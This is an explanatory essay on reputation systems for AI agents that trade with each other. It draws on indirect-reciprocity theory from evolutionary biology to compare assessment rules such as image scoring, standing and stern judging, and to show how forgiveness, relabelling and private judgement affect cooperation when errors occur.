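# Forgiveness and relabelling in reputation systems for AI agents

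## The problem and the basic model

A reputation system, such as seller ratings on a shopping site, collects reports on how the members of a market have behaved and shows them to others who are deciding whom to deal with. AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks for someone, need similar records now that they have started to trade with each other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long experiment among the AI developer's staff, agents acting for 69 employees made 186 deals for real goods worth just over $4,000, without anyone approving the deals first. The employees shared an office and handed the goods over in person, so a cheat would have been easier to find than among strangers on an open network. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires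 open global standards* (2026) that there is still no reliable way to confirm who or what is behind a transaction started by an agent.

Records of past conduct can fill part of that gap, but they contain mistakes. The designer of such a record must decide how easily an agent gets a bad mark, how long the mark lasts and what removes it. The designer must also decide what the mark attaches to, since an operator (the person or organisation that runs an agent) can rename, copy or modify the agent. Much of the relevant theory comes from evolutionary biology, where researchers asked why anyone helps strangers who will never repay them.

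### A supplier with one bad report

Suppose a small firm's purchasing agent needs 2,000 customer addresses checked by Friday. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) describes a similar procurement agent that queries suppliers, compares prices and issues purchase orders. The best offer comes from a supplier agent that the purchaser has never dealt with. The supplier's record holds one bad report, from a customer who paid and says that nothing arrived. The supplier's operator may have pocketed the money, an outage may have stopped the job halfway, or the file may have arrived and the customer looked in the wrong folder. The purchaser sees the same report in every case, although it should avoid a fraud, could reasonably risk a small order with a supplier that had one outage, and should ignore a mistaken report.

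It would help to know how anyone checked the complaint. *AgentReputation* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) points out that verification in agent marketplaces ranges from light automated tests to costly expert review. It adds that skill at one kind of task does not reliably carry over to another, so a botched address check may be weak evidence about the same agent's translations. The length of the record also matters, because one complaint in three jobs is more worrying than one in three hundred. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) therefore separates the level of a reputation from its maturity, the amount of evidence behind it.

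If these two agents traded every week, the purchaser could keep its own score and stop ordering after a bad delivery. Biologists call this direct reciprocity. According to *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006), it can sustain cooperation only if the probability that the same two parties meet again exceeds the ratio of what the giver loses by helping to what the receiver gains. For agents that pick the best offer from thousands of strangers, that probability is close to zero, so the threat of losing one customer's next order means little. But the supplier can still lose everyone else's business. Under indirect reciprocity, third parties help those who have helped others. This relies on the collective memories of a group rather than each individual's memories of a partner, according to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*.

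Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, study a game in which no two agents meet twice. They prove that if only the two parties to an interaction see what happened, the only equilibrium among self-interested agents is one in which nobody ever helps. Helping can be stable if everyone sees every act, or if the receiving party broadcasts a truthful report, provided that agents care enough about future income. Reports don't guarantee cooperation, since universal refusal remains an equilibrium even when agents gossip. A known last round also destroys cooperation, because nobody has a reason to help in that round, so nobody has one in the round before, and so on back to the start.

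### The donation game

Zhu and colleagues use the field's standard model, the donation game. One agent, the donor, can give up an amount c so that another, the recipient, gains a larger amount b. Helping is called cooperation and refusing is called defection. If the donor refuses, neither agent gains or loses anything, so the donor does better by refusing in any single encounter. But if c = 1, b = 5 and every agent is the donor once and the recipient once, each earns 4 when all of them help and 0 when none do.

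In the example, the purchaser is the donor and helps the supplier by giving it the order. The purchaser bears the risk and the checking costs, and the supplier gets the business. The supplier earned its reputation earlier, when it was the one that could deliver or hold back. The example fits the donation game only loosely, because a real purchase normally benefits both sides. In the game, the donor gains nothing from the help itself, so its only reason to help is the effect on how others will treat it later.

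Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, analysed a population with two types of agent, each labelled good or bad according only to its last act as a donor. Discriminators help recipients labelled good and refuse those labelled bad, while defectors never help. A discriminator knows a given partner's label with probability q and otherwise assumes that the partner is good. Nowak and Sigmund show that selection favours discriminators with a kinder view of unknown partners, provided discriminators are common enough for reputation to work.

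Whether discriminators can hold out against defectors follows from four payoffs, which Nowak sets out in general form. With b = 5 and c = 1 they are:

| | Partner is a discriminator | Partner is a defector |
|---|---|---|
| A discriminator earns | b − c = 4 | −c(1 − q) = −(1 − q) |
| A defector earns | b(1 − q) = 5(1 − q) | 0 |

Two discriminators help each other and earn 4 each. A defector gets help from a discriminator only when the discriminator does not know its label, which happens with probability 1 − q. A lone defector among discriminators therefore earns 5(1 − q) on average, and it does worse than they do if 4 > 5(1 − q), that is, if q > 0.2. In general the requirement is b − c > b(1 − q), which reduces to

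q > c/b.

The chance of knowing a partner's label must exceed the cost-to-benefit ratio of helping. If helping cost 4 instead of 1, agents would need to know more than 80 per cent of their partners' labels.

This minimum applies to a rare defector in a population that already consists of discriminators. For discriminators to win from an even split, q must exceed one third with the same numbers. In Nowak and Sigmund's fuller model, a defector starts with a good label and loses it only when it first acts as donor, so agents must stay long enough for the bad label to affect how others treat them. The average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), which is 1.5 when agents know every label, 2.3 when they know half and 9 when they know a quarter, and grows without limit as q falls towards 0.2. The population also needs enough discriminators at the start. If agents know half of all labels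 and play five rounds on average, the model's threshold is 60 per cent of the population; if they know every label, it is 30 per cent.

These results describe strategies that spread by reproduction or imitation, but operators don't build purchasing agents that way. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the same condition for software agents that learn from their own rewards. Discriminators are stable only when γq > c/b, where γ is the weight an agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to the present one. An agent that knows half of all labels must then value the next round at more than 40 per cent of the present one. The learning task was narrow, since the agents always refused bad recipients and had only to learn whether to help good ones. Still, the result gives some reason to apply a formula from biology to software.

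How large q can be depends on how many agents see each act. Nowak and Sigmund simulated groups in which an average of ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each act and the benefit of help was ten times its cost. Cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100. Ten onlookers are half of the smallest group and a tenth of the largest. In a market of many thousands of agents, almost none would see a given act directly, so q would depend on reports that agents store or pass on.

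### Errors, and who keeps the labels

So far we have assumed that every label is correct. The outage and the mistaken reviewer break that assumption in different ways, and *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) gives each type of error its own probability. In an execution error, such as the outage, a donor that means to help fails to do so. In an assessment error, such as the reviewer's mistake, an observer assigns the opposite of the label that the rules prescribe. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) defines execution errors more broadly, so that an intended refusal can also turn into help. This is unlikely when helping means checking 2,000 addresses.

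The two errors need different remedies. After an outage, the report is true because the customer paid and got nothing. Checking the facts again will only confirm the report, so the supplier has to appeal to its intentions or to what it does next. When the reviewer has overlooked the file, the report is false, and a delivery log may be enough to show that.

An assessment rule determines the donor's new label from an observed act. This rule and a rule for whom to help together form a norm, as the term is used in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* and the rest of this literature. Nowak and Sigmund's assessment rule is about as simple as one can be, because any refusal to help earns a bad label, even if the recipient is a known cheat. Several named rules treat that case differently.

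It also matters whether agents share their labels. Under public assessment, each agent has one label that everybody uses, so a mistaken reviewer misleads the whole market. Under private assessment, each agent keeps its own labels and makes its own errors independently, so two agents that watched the same delivery can form opposite opinions of the supplier. (In the case where Zhu and colleagues find that cooperation fails, by contrast, outsiders learn nothing.) Actual systems can mix the two. A registry, which is a shared store of agents' identities and reports about them, makes the raw reports public, but each reader may still weigh them in its own way. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines one such registry on the Ethereum blockchain.

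### Forgiveness and relabelling

Forgiveness means any rule that keeps a bad act from leading to a bad label, or that ends a bad label. It can come before the label, as tolerance. For example, the purchaser might wait for a second complaint before it treats the supplier as bad. There is a precedent in direct reciprocity. Tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the partner's last move, cannot correct mistakes, and Nowak describes how one accidental defection sets off a long run of retaliation. A more generous version cooperates after a defection with probability 1 − c/b, which is 0.8 with the numbers used above.

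Later good conduct may remove a bad label. In Nowak and Sigmund's two-label model, a single helpful act restores the good label, but agents in that model keep getting turns as donors whatever their label. A supplier that nobody hires has no job on which to prove itself. Expiry avoids this problem because the label lapses after a set time regardless of what the agent does, but for the same reason it gives the agent no particular incentive to improve.

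Relabelling changes the label for reasons other than forgiveness. If the reviewer finds the missing file and withdraws the complaint, the registry corrects its record because the agent did nothing wrong. A label can also become outdated. An agent's behaviour depends on its configuration (its model, instructions, tools and memory), and the operator may have replaced any of these since the bad report. The report is then true of the old configuration but may be a poor guide to the new one. Similarly, a careless configuration can inherit the good label that a careful one earned. An operator can also drop a bad label by bringing the agent back under a new identity, which economists call whitewashing. Gatta and colleagues conclude that reputation alone may fail to discipline agents where this is easy to do.

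Choosing among these remedies is hard mainly because the purchaser does not know which history lies behind the bad report. A rule lenient enough to spare the supplier with the outage will also spare some frauds. A label that ends too easily does not deter fraud, but mistaken labels accumulate if labels last too long.

In the donation game, refusing to help saves the donor 1. If discriminators know half of all labels and a bad label lasts only through the agent's next turn as recipient, an agent that refuses loses 2.5 on average, which is enough to deter it. But if the chance that the label is still in force at that turn falls below 40 per cent, the expected loss is less than 1 and the agent gains by refusing. Gatta and colleagues make the same point about markets, that the faster an agent can get back to valuable business after misconduct, the weaker the deterrent. In Nowak and Sigmund's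 simulations, too much leniency also does harm over the longer run. Agents that help everyone, whatever the recipient's record, gradually spread among the discriminators, and their presence lets defectors return. Cooperation lasted much longer in simulations without these unconditional helpers.

Suppose that an honest supplier fails one job in fifty because of outages. After 35 jobs it is more likely than not to have at least one bad report, and after 100 jobs the chance is 87 per cent. If a single report brings a permanent bad label, the market eventually excludes most of its experienced honest suppliers along with the cheats. Some proposals would move towards such permanent labels. *The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests "negative credentials", cryptographic attestations of misbehaviour that would persistently affect an agent's reputation. A signature can show who issued a complaint and that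 nobody has altered it since, but a reviewer who looked in the wrong folder could sign a false complaint in good faith. Zhu and colleagues illustrate how public records sustain cooperation using an equally unforgiving strategy, in which donors help only those who have never defected. The strategy works in their example because no agent there fails by accident.

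## Rules for assigning good and bad labels

Suppose the supplier in the earlier example already has a bad label, and the purchasing agent refuses to give it the order. Other agents can see this and need a rule for how the refusal affects the purchaser's label. The best-known assessment rules differ mainly in how they treat donors that meet a bad recipient, and those differences largely determine whether cooperation survives mistakes.

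### Four assessment rules

*The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2017) compares four rules. The table shows the donor's new label under each rule.

| Rule | Donor helps a good recipient | Donor refuses a good recipient | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
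| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

The economist Robert Sugden proposed standing, the oldest of these rules, in 1986. As Milinski (2016) describes it in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, everybody starts in good standing and loses it only by failing to help a recipient in good standing. A donor can therefore refuse to help a known cheat without losing good standing, and researchers call such a refusal justified defection.

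Nowak and Sigmund introduced image scoring in 1998. In the original version, an agent's score rises by one point when it helps and falls by one when it refuses. The two-label version described earlier records only the latest act. Image scoring is a first-order rule because an observer needs to know only what the donor did. The other three are second-order rules because the observer must also know the recipient's label.

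In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found that stern judging emerged from selection and mutation in an evolutionary model in which groups as well as individuals competed. They describe it as "implacable punishment" compensated by "prompt forgiving". A donor must refuse bad recipients to keep a good label, but an agent that has lost its good label can regain it with one correct act. Shunning is the strictest of the four rules because an agent can earn a good label only by helping a good recipient.

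A purchaser that gives a small trial order to a supplier with a bad label would keep its own good label under image scoring and standing, but lose it under stern judging and shunning. Stern judging and shunning therefore discourage orders that could let a wrongly labelled supplier prove itself.

### Why image scoring fails under errors

Take a population that consists entirely of discriminators and uses image scoring. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, describe how a single accident spreads through it:

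1. Agent A means to help, but an outage stops it. A gets a bad label.
2. Agent C meets A, sees the bad label and refuses to help, as a discriminator should.
3. C gets a bad label too, because image scoring ignores the reason for a refusal.
4. Agent D meets C, refuses it and gets a bad label in turn.

A can recover by helping the next good agent it meets, but by then C may have passed its bad label on to D. Only A made a mistake, since C and D did what their strategy requires, and no agent in the population was trying to cheat.

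C also has a reason to stop discriminating. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) calculate what a good label is worth in a model where every agent is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round. An agent is the recipient once, on average, between one turn as donor and the next. If donors help only recipients with good labels, and an agent's next act as donor replaces its label, a good label is worth one act of help, or b.

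With b = 5, c = 1 and no further errors, C saves 1 by refusing A but gives up 5, so it would do better to help A despite A's bad label. Under simple standing, C keeps its good label either way, so it saves 1 by refusing and loses nothing. Under stern judging, C would lose both the 1 and its good label by helping A. Under shunning, C gets a bad label whatever it does, so it might as well refuse and save the 1.

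These calculations show exactly how image scoring is unstable. A bad label has consequences only if discriminators refuse to help recipients who have one, but under image scoring discriminators lose more by refusing than they gain. Agents that help everyone avoid this loss, so they become more common, which then allows defectors to spread.

Doubts about image scoring appeared soon after Nowak and Sigmund's papers. Xia, Gracia-Lázaro and Moreno (2020), in *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation*, report that Leimar and Hammerstein (2001) studied a population with a more complex structure and found standing much more effective than image scoring. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, then added agents' mistakes to the model and showed that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity under these conditions, whereas cooperation under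 a standing strategy is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a rare agent with a different strategy does worse than the rest.

The negative result applies most clearly to two-label scoring. Milinski notes that later theoretical work has re-established scoring as a workable strategy in some models. A score that adds up many past acts is less fragile, because one justified refusal hardly changes it.

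### Good labels with 1 per cent errors

A short calculation shows how much the treatment of justified refusals matters. Assume that assessment is public, all agents are discriminators, execution errors and assessment errors each occur at a rate of 1 per cent, and refusals always succeed. Let h be the share of agents with good labels.

A donor that meets a good recipient tries to help. It gets a good label if it succeeds and the observer labels it correctly, or if it fails and the observer mislabels it. The probability of a good label is therefore 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802 under all four rules.

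A donor that meets a bad recipient refuses. Under standing this refusal should earn a good label, and it does so with probability 0.99. Once the share of good labels has settled down, it must satisfy

h = 0.9802h + 0.99(1 − h),

which gives h ≈ 0.98. Under image scoring the same refusal earns a good label only if the observer makes a mistake, so the equation becomes

h = 0.9802h + 0.01(1 − h),

and h ≈ 0.34. Glynatsi and colleagues derive the general equation behind both cases and show that it has exactly one solution between 0 and 1. The population reaches that share whatever labels it starts with, provided that there are some assessment errors.

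The agents, their strategy and the error rates are the same under standing and image scoring. Only the label for refusing a bad recipient differs, and it accounts for the whole gap between 98 per cent under standing and 34 per cent under image scoring. Stern judging also gives 98 per cent, and shunning 34 per cent, because discriminators never help a bad recipient here and so the label for doing so has no effect.

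Under every rule, direct mistakes give a bad label to just under 2 per cent of donors that meet a good recipient. Under standing, these mistakes lead to almost no further bad labels, and the share of bad labels stays at about 2 per cent. Under image scoring, each bad label leads on average to 0.97 more in the next round, so a single mistake produces about 34 bad labels before its effects die out. Once the population has settled down, 99 per cent of new bad labels under this rule go to donors that refused a bad recipient.

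Better verification makes image scoring perform worse. If assessment errors fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent while 1 per cent of attempts to help still fail, the share of good labels rises to 99 per cent under standing but drops from 34 per cent to 8 per cent under image scoring. With no assessment errors, image scoring ends with no good labels, because only observers who mistakenly approve of a refusal break the chain of bad labels. An operator using image scoring would gain nothing by spending money on more accurate records until it changed the rule.

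Under image scoring, agents have a strong incentive to abandon discrimination. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, with b = 5 and c = 1, each discriminator earns 3.88 under standing, close to the maximum of 4, but only 1.33 under image scoring. A lone agent that helps everyone would earn 3.86 among the image scorers, almost three times as much as they do, because its label is nearly always good.

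Excusing refusals can help defectors pass as good, because under standing a defector gets a good label whenever it refuses a bad recipient. This is rare in the settled population, where only 2 per cent of recipients are bad. Including the observers' mistakes, a lone defector has a good label about 3 per cent of the time and earns 0.14, against 3.88 for the discriminators. Defectors get good labels more often as bad labels become more common. If half of all agents had bad labels, a defector would have a good label half the time.

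Sasaki and colleagues used the same error rates in simulations where discriminators, unconditional helpers and defectors competed. They placed 400 agents on a ring, varied how many neighbours each could interact with, and let agents copy neighbours that earned more. With shared labels and a large enough benefit, standing and stern judging both led to almost full cooperation, and almost all agents were discriminators.

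Under shunning, discriminators also took over, but the rate of helping never exceeded about 60 per cent. This fits the incentives described above, because refusing a bad recipient is a donor's best choice under shunning, even though the donor loses its good label. The rate was higher than 34 per cent, probably because all labels returned to good after every 50 rounds, before the damage had reached its full extent.

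Image scoring reached about 80 per cent at best, with discriminators in the minority. Unconditional helpers, whose labels stay good, partly offset the damage. But image scoring failed when each agent could interact with a large part of the population. An open market, where any agent may deal with any other, is more like that case than like a ring of close neighbours.

### The leading eight

Rules other than standing and stern judging also survive errors. The biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for them systematically in work published in 2004 and 2006. They let a donor's new label depend on its previous label, its act and the recipient's label. With two donor labels, two recipient labels and two acts, there are eight situations to assess. A rule can assign good or bad to each, which gives 256 assessment rules. Donors choose whether to help in each of the four combinations of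 donor and recipient labels, which gives 16 action rules. Pairing each assessment rule with each action rule gives 4,096 norms.

Eight of these norms keep cooperation close to complete when errors are rare, and also resist every rare alternative strategy whenever b exceeds c. Researchers call them the leading eight. They agree on five of the eight assessments:

- A good donor that helps a good recipient stays good.
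- A good donor that refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- A bad donor that refuses a good recipient stays bad.
- A good donor that refuses a bad recipient stays good.
- A bad donor that helps a good recipient becomes good.

Each of the other three assessments can be either good or bad, which gives the eight norms (2 × 2 × 2). The table uses the numbering and names from Glynatsi and colleagues.

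| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | good | good | bad |
| L2, consistent standing | bad | good | bad |
| L3, simple standing | good | good | good |
| L4 | good | bad | good |
| L5 | bad | good | good |
| L6, stern judging | bad | bad | good |
| L7, staying | good | bad | bad |
| L8, judging | bad | bad | bad |

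Under every norm, donors help good recipients, and good donors refuse bad recipients. When both are bad, L1 and L2 give the donor a good label only for helping, so the donor helps. Under the other six norms, the donor refuses.

The three free assessments can be either good or bad because they hardly ever matter. A good donor that follows its norm never helps a bad recipient, and one that did would lose c and earn, at best, the same label as for refusing. If 2 per cent of agents have bad labels, two bad agents meet in only one encounter in 2,500. With the error rates used above, all eight norms settle at the same share of good labels, 98.0 per cent.

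Fujimoto and Ohtsuki call the last of the five fixed assessments "apology and forgiveness". Image scoring includes it too, as does shunning, so a route back to a good label is not enough. A condition that Glynatsi and colleagues derive for full cooperation explains what else is necessary. Consider one bad agent in a population where everybody else is good. In each round it is, on average, a donor once and a recipient once. As a donor it meets a good agent and recovers its label with probability r. As a recipient it meets a good donor that refuses it, and that donor keeps its good label with probability s. Bad labels die out if agents lose them faster than they pass them on, which requires r > 1 − s, or

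r + s > 1.

Under the leading eight, r and s both equal 1. Under image scoring and shunning, r = 1 but s = 0, so the sum is exactly 1. Each bad label lasts one turn and creates another, while mistakes keep adding more. Rules with no route back have r = 0 and fail the condition even if they excuse every justified refusal. When a rule always assigns the same label in the same situation, r and s can only be 0 or 1, so the rule needs both the excuse and the route back to meet the condition.

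Glynatsi and colleagues also describe sixteen "secondary" norms, under which a bad donor regains its good label without helping anyone, by refusing a good recipient. These norms require a larger benefit from cooperation than the leading eight do. A bad agent goes without help once but also saves the cost of helping once, so a good label is worth only b − c. This must exceed c, so b must be more than twice c. Under the leading eight, a bad agent has to help, at cost c, to recover, so a bad label saves it nothing and any b greater than c is enough.

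With errors, b must exceed c by a margin. For simple standing and stern judging, Glynatsi and colleagues find that cooperation is stable if

b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − e)],

where μ is the rate of assessment errors and e the rate at which attempts to help fail. At 1 per cent each, the benefit of help must exceed its cost by about 3 per cent. At 10 per cent each, it must exceed the cost by 39 per cent. If observers sometimes mistake a refusal for help, perhaps because defectors hide what they did, the threshold rises further.

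The threshold is the same for both norms, but an agent loses more by departing from stern judging. Each time an unconditional helper among discriminators helps a bad recipient, it loses 1 under standing and nearly 6 under stern judging, where it also loses its good label. Stern judging therefore protects better against the slow spread of unconditional helpers. This advantage depends on shared labels, and when agents judge separately, stern judging does far worse than standing.

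The free assessments do matter if most labels have already gone bad. Suppose every agent has a bad label, perhaps after a faulty registry update, and each then acts as donor once per round. Under six of the eight norms, at least 98 per cent of labels are good again after one round. Under L7 and L8, a bad donor that refuses a bad recipient stays bad, so recovery can't start until observers mistakenly label a few agents good and the others can earn good labels by helping them. With a 1 per cent error rate, it takes nine rounds for more than 90 per cent of labels to become good.

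Slower recovery has the benefit of making a good label worth more, because a bad one lasts longer. Glynatsi and colleagues find that L7 remains stable over a wider range of costs and error rates than any other member of the leading eight.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, extend the search to groups, where each member decides whether to contribute to a common pool. In groups of three, they find 128 norms that keep cooperation high even when cooperating brings only a small benefit. Under all 128, agents contribute if all the other members are good, and a good agent does not contribute if exactly one of the others is bad. For groups of two, the same principle gives the leading eight norms.

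When agents interact in groups, under 12 of the 128 norms a population that starts with too few good labels ends up with almost none, because a bad agent is rarely in a group where it could earn a good label back. This cannot happen when agents interact in pairs. If several agents usually work on a job together, the designer of a registry should not assume that labels will recover by themselves after a large failure.

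### Whether people excuse justified refusals

People do not seem to follow the theory closely. Milinski describes a 2001 experiment in which he and colleagues tested whether people use standing or image scoring. Each of the 23 groups had six ordinary participants and one player secretly instructed to always refuse to give. Under either rule, the others should refuse to give to this player in return, but only image scorers would then penalise those who had refused.

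Over 16 rounds, participants penalised these justified refusals almost as often as image scoring predicts and far more often than standing predicts. The refusers seem to have expected this, since they refused other players less often, apparently to make up for refusing the instructed one. Making up for it would have been pointless if they had expected others to excuse them. Twelve of the groups received extra information about recipients' past conduct, which made no obvious difference.

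Other evidence is less one-sided. Glynatsi and colleagues regard human behaviour as largely consistent with the principles behind the leading eight, but describe the findings on justified refusals as mixed. Sasaki and colleagues cite an experiment in which some participants did consider the recipient's record.

Milinski's explanation is that standing requires too much information. To judge whether an agent's refusal was justified, an observer must know whether the recipient was bad. If the recipient was bad because of an earlier refusal, the observer must know whether that refusal was justified, and so on. If the record of one earlier interaction is missing, the observer may be unable to tell. By contrast, an agent with an image score of +15 still has a positive score if a few interactions are missing.

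This cannot be the whole explanation for the 2001 result, because the participants had watched every interaction. Milinski suggests that standing may have failed too often in the past, so people now prefer a cruder rule that works with incomplete information. The experiment did not test that history, but it does show that people may not apply a rule that works in theory. This matters if people write the reviews that agents rely on.

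Software can avoid tracing a long chain of earlier acts. Xia and colleagues' simulated agents check only whether the recipient helped or refused in its last act. This takes little computation, but it also excuses donors that refuse an agent whose last refusal was justified. A registry can do better by storing the recipient's label at the time of each act, so that nobody has to reconstruct it. Sasaki and colleagues point out that under second-order rules, agents are tempted to leave assessment to others, and that an institution that assesses everyone in advance can remove this problem.

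A registry that rates suppliers by the share of job requests they accept is using image scoring. A supplier loses points for turning down a customer with a record of not paying, just as it would for turning down an honest one. Readers of the registry cannot apply standing instead unless it also stores the customer's label.

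## How errors spread when agents judge separately

Simple standing and stern judging kept 98 per cent of labels good in the earlier calculation because all agents used the same label for any given agent. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* traces this assumption to Ohtsuki and Iwasa's original work, where a central authority in effect watches everyone and assigns the labels. Purchasing agents that keep their own records have no such authority. If one misreads a delivery log, it will hold a label that the others don't and judge later events differently as a result.

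### One misjudgement among four agents

Take four agents, A, B, C and D, that all regard each other as good. B helps C, but A misreads the log and gives B a bad label. Suppose that nobody makes another mistake and that everyone sees every act. Under stern judging, events could continue like this:

1. C helps B. To B, C and D this is help for a good recipient, so C stays good. To A it is help for a bad recipient, so A labels C bad.
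2. D helps C. A now labels D bad for the same reason, while the others still regard D as good.
3. A meets D and refuses to help. A considers its refusal justified. The others have seen A refuse a good agent, so they label A bad.

A now regards the other three as bad, and they regard A as bad. No further act can change this. When B, C and D help each other, A sees them helping bad agents. When they refuse to help A, A sees them refusing a good agent, because it regards itself as good. When A refuses to help them, they likewise see A refusing good agents. All four follow the same rule correctly and agree on every fact except the original delivery.

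The outcome depends on B's next role. If B is the next donor, it helps someone A regards as good, and A labels B good again. If B is a recipient first, a second disagreement appears. If C or D is the donor, A labels that agent bad for helping B. If A is the donor, the others label A bad for refusing to help B. B is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient next, so the first misjudgement is as likely to produce another disagreement as to disappear.

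Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) derive the exact odds for this situation in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*. Under stern judging, a group of N agents returns to full agreement with probability 1 − 1/N and otherwise ends in the permanent split. For four agents, the chance of a split is one in four.

Under simple standing, the first two steps don't spread the disagreement about B. A still regards B as bad, but any act towards a bad recipient earns a good label, so A and the others agree that C is good. The disagreement can spread at first only if A meets B and refuses to help, which makes A look bad to the others. Even then, A can regain its good label by helping C or D. Hilbe and colleagues prove that a group using simple standing always recovers from a single disagreement.

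The transition probabilities imply that even a group of four takes an average of 5.7 interactions to recover under simple standing. The average under stern judging is 4.3, but this counts only the cases that recover, and many of the slower ones end in the split instead. In larger groups, recovery takes longer under stern judging than under simple standing. Among 50 agents, a single disagreement lasts an average of 175 interactions under stern judging and just over 50 under simple standing.

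### When errors keep arriving

Real agents would make new mistakes before they had resolved the old ones. To see where this leads under stern judging, let d be the share of agents about whom two observers disagree, and let e be the rate of assessment errors. Exactly one of the two observers errs with probability x = 2e(1 − e). They end up with different labels for a donor if they already disagreed about the recipient and neither or both of them err, or if they agreed about the recipient and exactly one errs. After every agent has acted once as donor, the new level of disagreement is therefore

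d′ = d(1 − x) + (1 − d)x.

If e is above zero, d settles only at 1/2, where two observers agree no more often than they would by chance. A lower error rate slows the move towards 1/2 but doesn't prevent it. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the distance between d and 1/2 halves about every 17 turns as donor.

In *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2022), Fujimoto and Ohtsuki developed a way to calculate such results for whole populations. They define an agent's goodness as the share of the population that regards it as good, and work out how goodness is distributed once labels have settled. Their follow-up, *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, shows that under stern judging, every agent has a goodness of 1/2, even those that almost never help. Discriminators then help about half of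 the time and cannot tell each other from defectors.

Simple standing avoids this because observers who disagree about a recipient still agree about a donor that helps it. Only refusals carry the disagreement forward, and refusals are rare. With 1 per cent assessment errors and no execution errors, the formulas of Fujimoto and Ohtsuki give three groups of agents:

- About 98 per cent of agents are good in the eyes of 99 per cent of the population.
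- About 1 per cent have just refused a recipient that they alone had misjudged. Only 2 per cent of the population regards them as good.
- About 1 per cent have just refused an agent with a widely held bad label. Some 97 per cent of the population regards them as good.

Agents using simple standing therefore help in 98 per cent of encounters. If they shared labels and made the same errors, agents would help in 99 per cent of encounters under either rule. Judging separately lowers the rate of helping by one percentage point under simple standing and by 49 points under stern judging.

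### Which of the leading eight survive

Most of the leading eight do worse than this suggests once agents can change strategy. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 50 agents, with help worth five times as much to the recipient as the donor gave up. An agent not involved in an interaction saw it with probability 0.9, and each agent that saw it misread the donor's act with probability 0.05. On average, between two and three agents misread each interaction. Each norm competed with two other strategies, always helping and never helping, and agents tended to copy others that earned more.

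Four of the eight norms (simple standing, L4, L5 and stern judging) were in use less than 1 per cent of the time, and defection was in use for almost all of the rest. L8 (judging) was in use half of the time, but its followers regarded everyone as bad and never helped. L1 reached 30 per cent and L7 reached 24 per cent. Only L2 (consistent standing) prevailed, at 89 per cent. Even under L2, the average rate of helping rarely exceeded 65 per cent when the researchers varied the benefit, the error rate and the chance of seeing an act.

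Under all four failed norms, defectors can earn good labels by refusing to help each other, the same weakness described earlier for standing. In a population with equal numbers of discriminators, unconditional helpers and defectors, the discriminators regarded 31 per cent of defectors as good under simple standing and L4, 42 per cent under L5 and 50 per cent under stern judging.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki later analysed all eight norms mathematically and found that they fall into three groups. The assessments that separate the groups are among the three that hardly matter when agents share labels. The most important is the label given to a good donor that helps a bad recipient.

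| Norms | Label for a good donor that helps a bad recipient | Rate of helping when assessment errors are rare | Stable against rare unconditional helpers and defectors | Share of time in use in the 2018 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L3 (simple standing), L4, L7 | good | close to the maximum | if b is between 1 and 2 times c, as errors vanish | 30%, 0.5%, 0.1%, 24% |
| L2 (consistent standing), L5 | bad | about 80% | over a wider range | 89%, 0.5% |
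| L6 (stern judging), L8 (judging) | bad | at most 50% | L6 never; L8 only if b is very large relative to c | 0%, 50% (without any helping) |

L2 and L5 let disagreements spread but can also stop them. If A wrongly regards B as bad and C helps B, A labels C bad, as under stern judging. The next time C helps anyone, A labels C good again, even if A regards the recipient as bad. Under L6 and L8, a bad donor that helps a bad recipient stays bad.

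*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (Lee, Murase and Baek, 2021) supports the importance of this assessment using a different method. It replaces the two labels with scores between 0 and 1 and calculates whether a small disagreement grows or shrinks. A slightly lower opinion of a recipient can lower a donor's score in two ways: the donor helps a little less, and observers think less of help given to that recipient. Under all of the leading eight, the first effect alone is just large enough to keep a disagreement from shrinking. The second effect is zero for L1, L3, L4 and L7. For the other four it is positive, so small disagreements grow at first.

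### Reconciling the simulations with the analysis

Simple standing looks promising in the analysis but almost disappears in the simulations. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* attributes the conflict to different tests. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki asked whether a few agents with another strategy can spread in a large population that already uses the norm. The simulations measured how often each strategy takes over a small population where chance affects the outcome. The different tests explain part of the gap, but the size of the benefit probably explains more.

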